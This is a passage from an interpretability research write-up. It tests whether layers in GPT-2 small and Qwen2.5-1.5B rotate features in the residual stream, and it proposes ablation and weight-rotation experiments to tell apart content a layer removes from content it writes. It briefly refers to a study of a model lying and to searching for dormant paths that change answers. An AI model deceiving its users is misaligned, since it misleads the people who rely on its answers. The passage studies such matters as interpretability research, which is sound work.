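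In GPT-2 small, the researchers patched each block and measured how strongly the effect of changing one variable was concentrated in a few blocks. On a scale from 0 (an even spread) to 1 (a single block), the method averaged 0.71 over five tests, compared with 0.56 for clusters of sparse autoencoder features and 0.21 for random rotations. The clusters did better than the method on the raw measure in two of the tests. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, one block mainly affected the model's use of facts from training, and another mainly affected its use of claims in the prompt.

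This training never uses the model's output, so it can't search for a dormant path that changes an answer. But the rotation is still the researchers' choice of coordinates. To learn whether content moves, they would have to compare subspaces at different layers and trace the weights that connect them, which they suggest as future work.

### Testing whether the rotation itself matters

Oskin's value experiment shows that a rotation can damage a model, but the trained model doesn't make that rotation itself. The head patching in the lying study is also inconclusive, because it changed the factuality direction and the answer together. To test whether a model rotates features itself, an experiment has to separate the old content a layer removes from the new content it writes.

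In the plurality example, a layer rotated the class difference from (1, 0) to (0.316, 0.949). An experimenter could undo each half of this change separately:

| Edit after the layer | Class difference | What a change in behaviour would show |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the old component | (1, 0.949) | Removing old content matters |
| Delete the new component | (0.316, 0) | Writing new content matters |

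If only the second edit changes the model's behaviour, addition is enough to explain it. If both edits do, the model depends on removal as well as addition, though not necessarily in the proportions that make a rotation. The experimenter would also have to keep the stream's length the same, since later components read it after normalisation. Each edit would need to be compared with random edits of equal size.

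A further test would be to identify the component that reads the rotated content and then undo the layer's rotation. This should disrupt the component, and rotating its weights to match should repair it, just as rotating a probe compensates for rotating the activations. If the layer had written information that wasn't in the earlier state, rotating the component's weights couldn't recover it. The repair should also work on texts and concepts that weren't used to fit the rotation, since a rotation of the whole stream has enough free parameters to fit a small sample almost perfectly.
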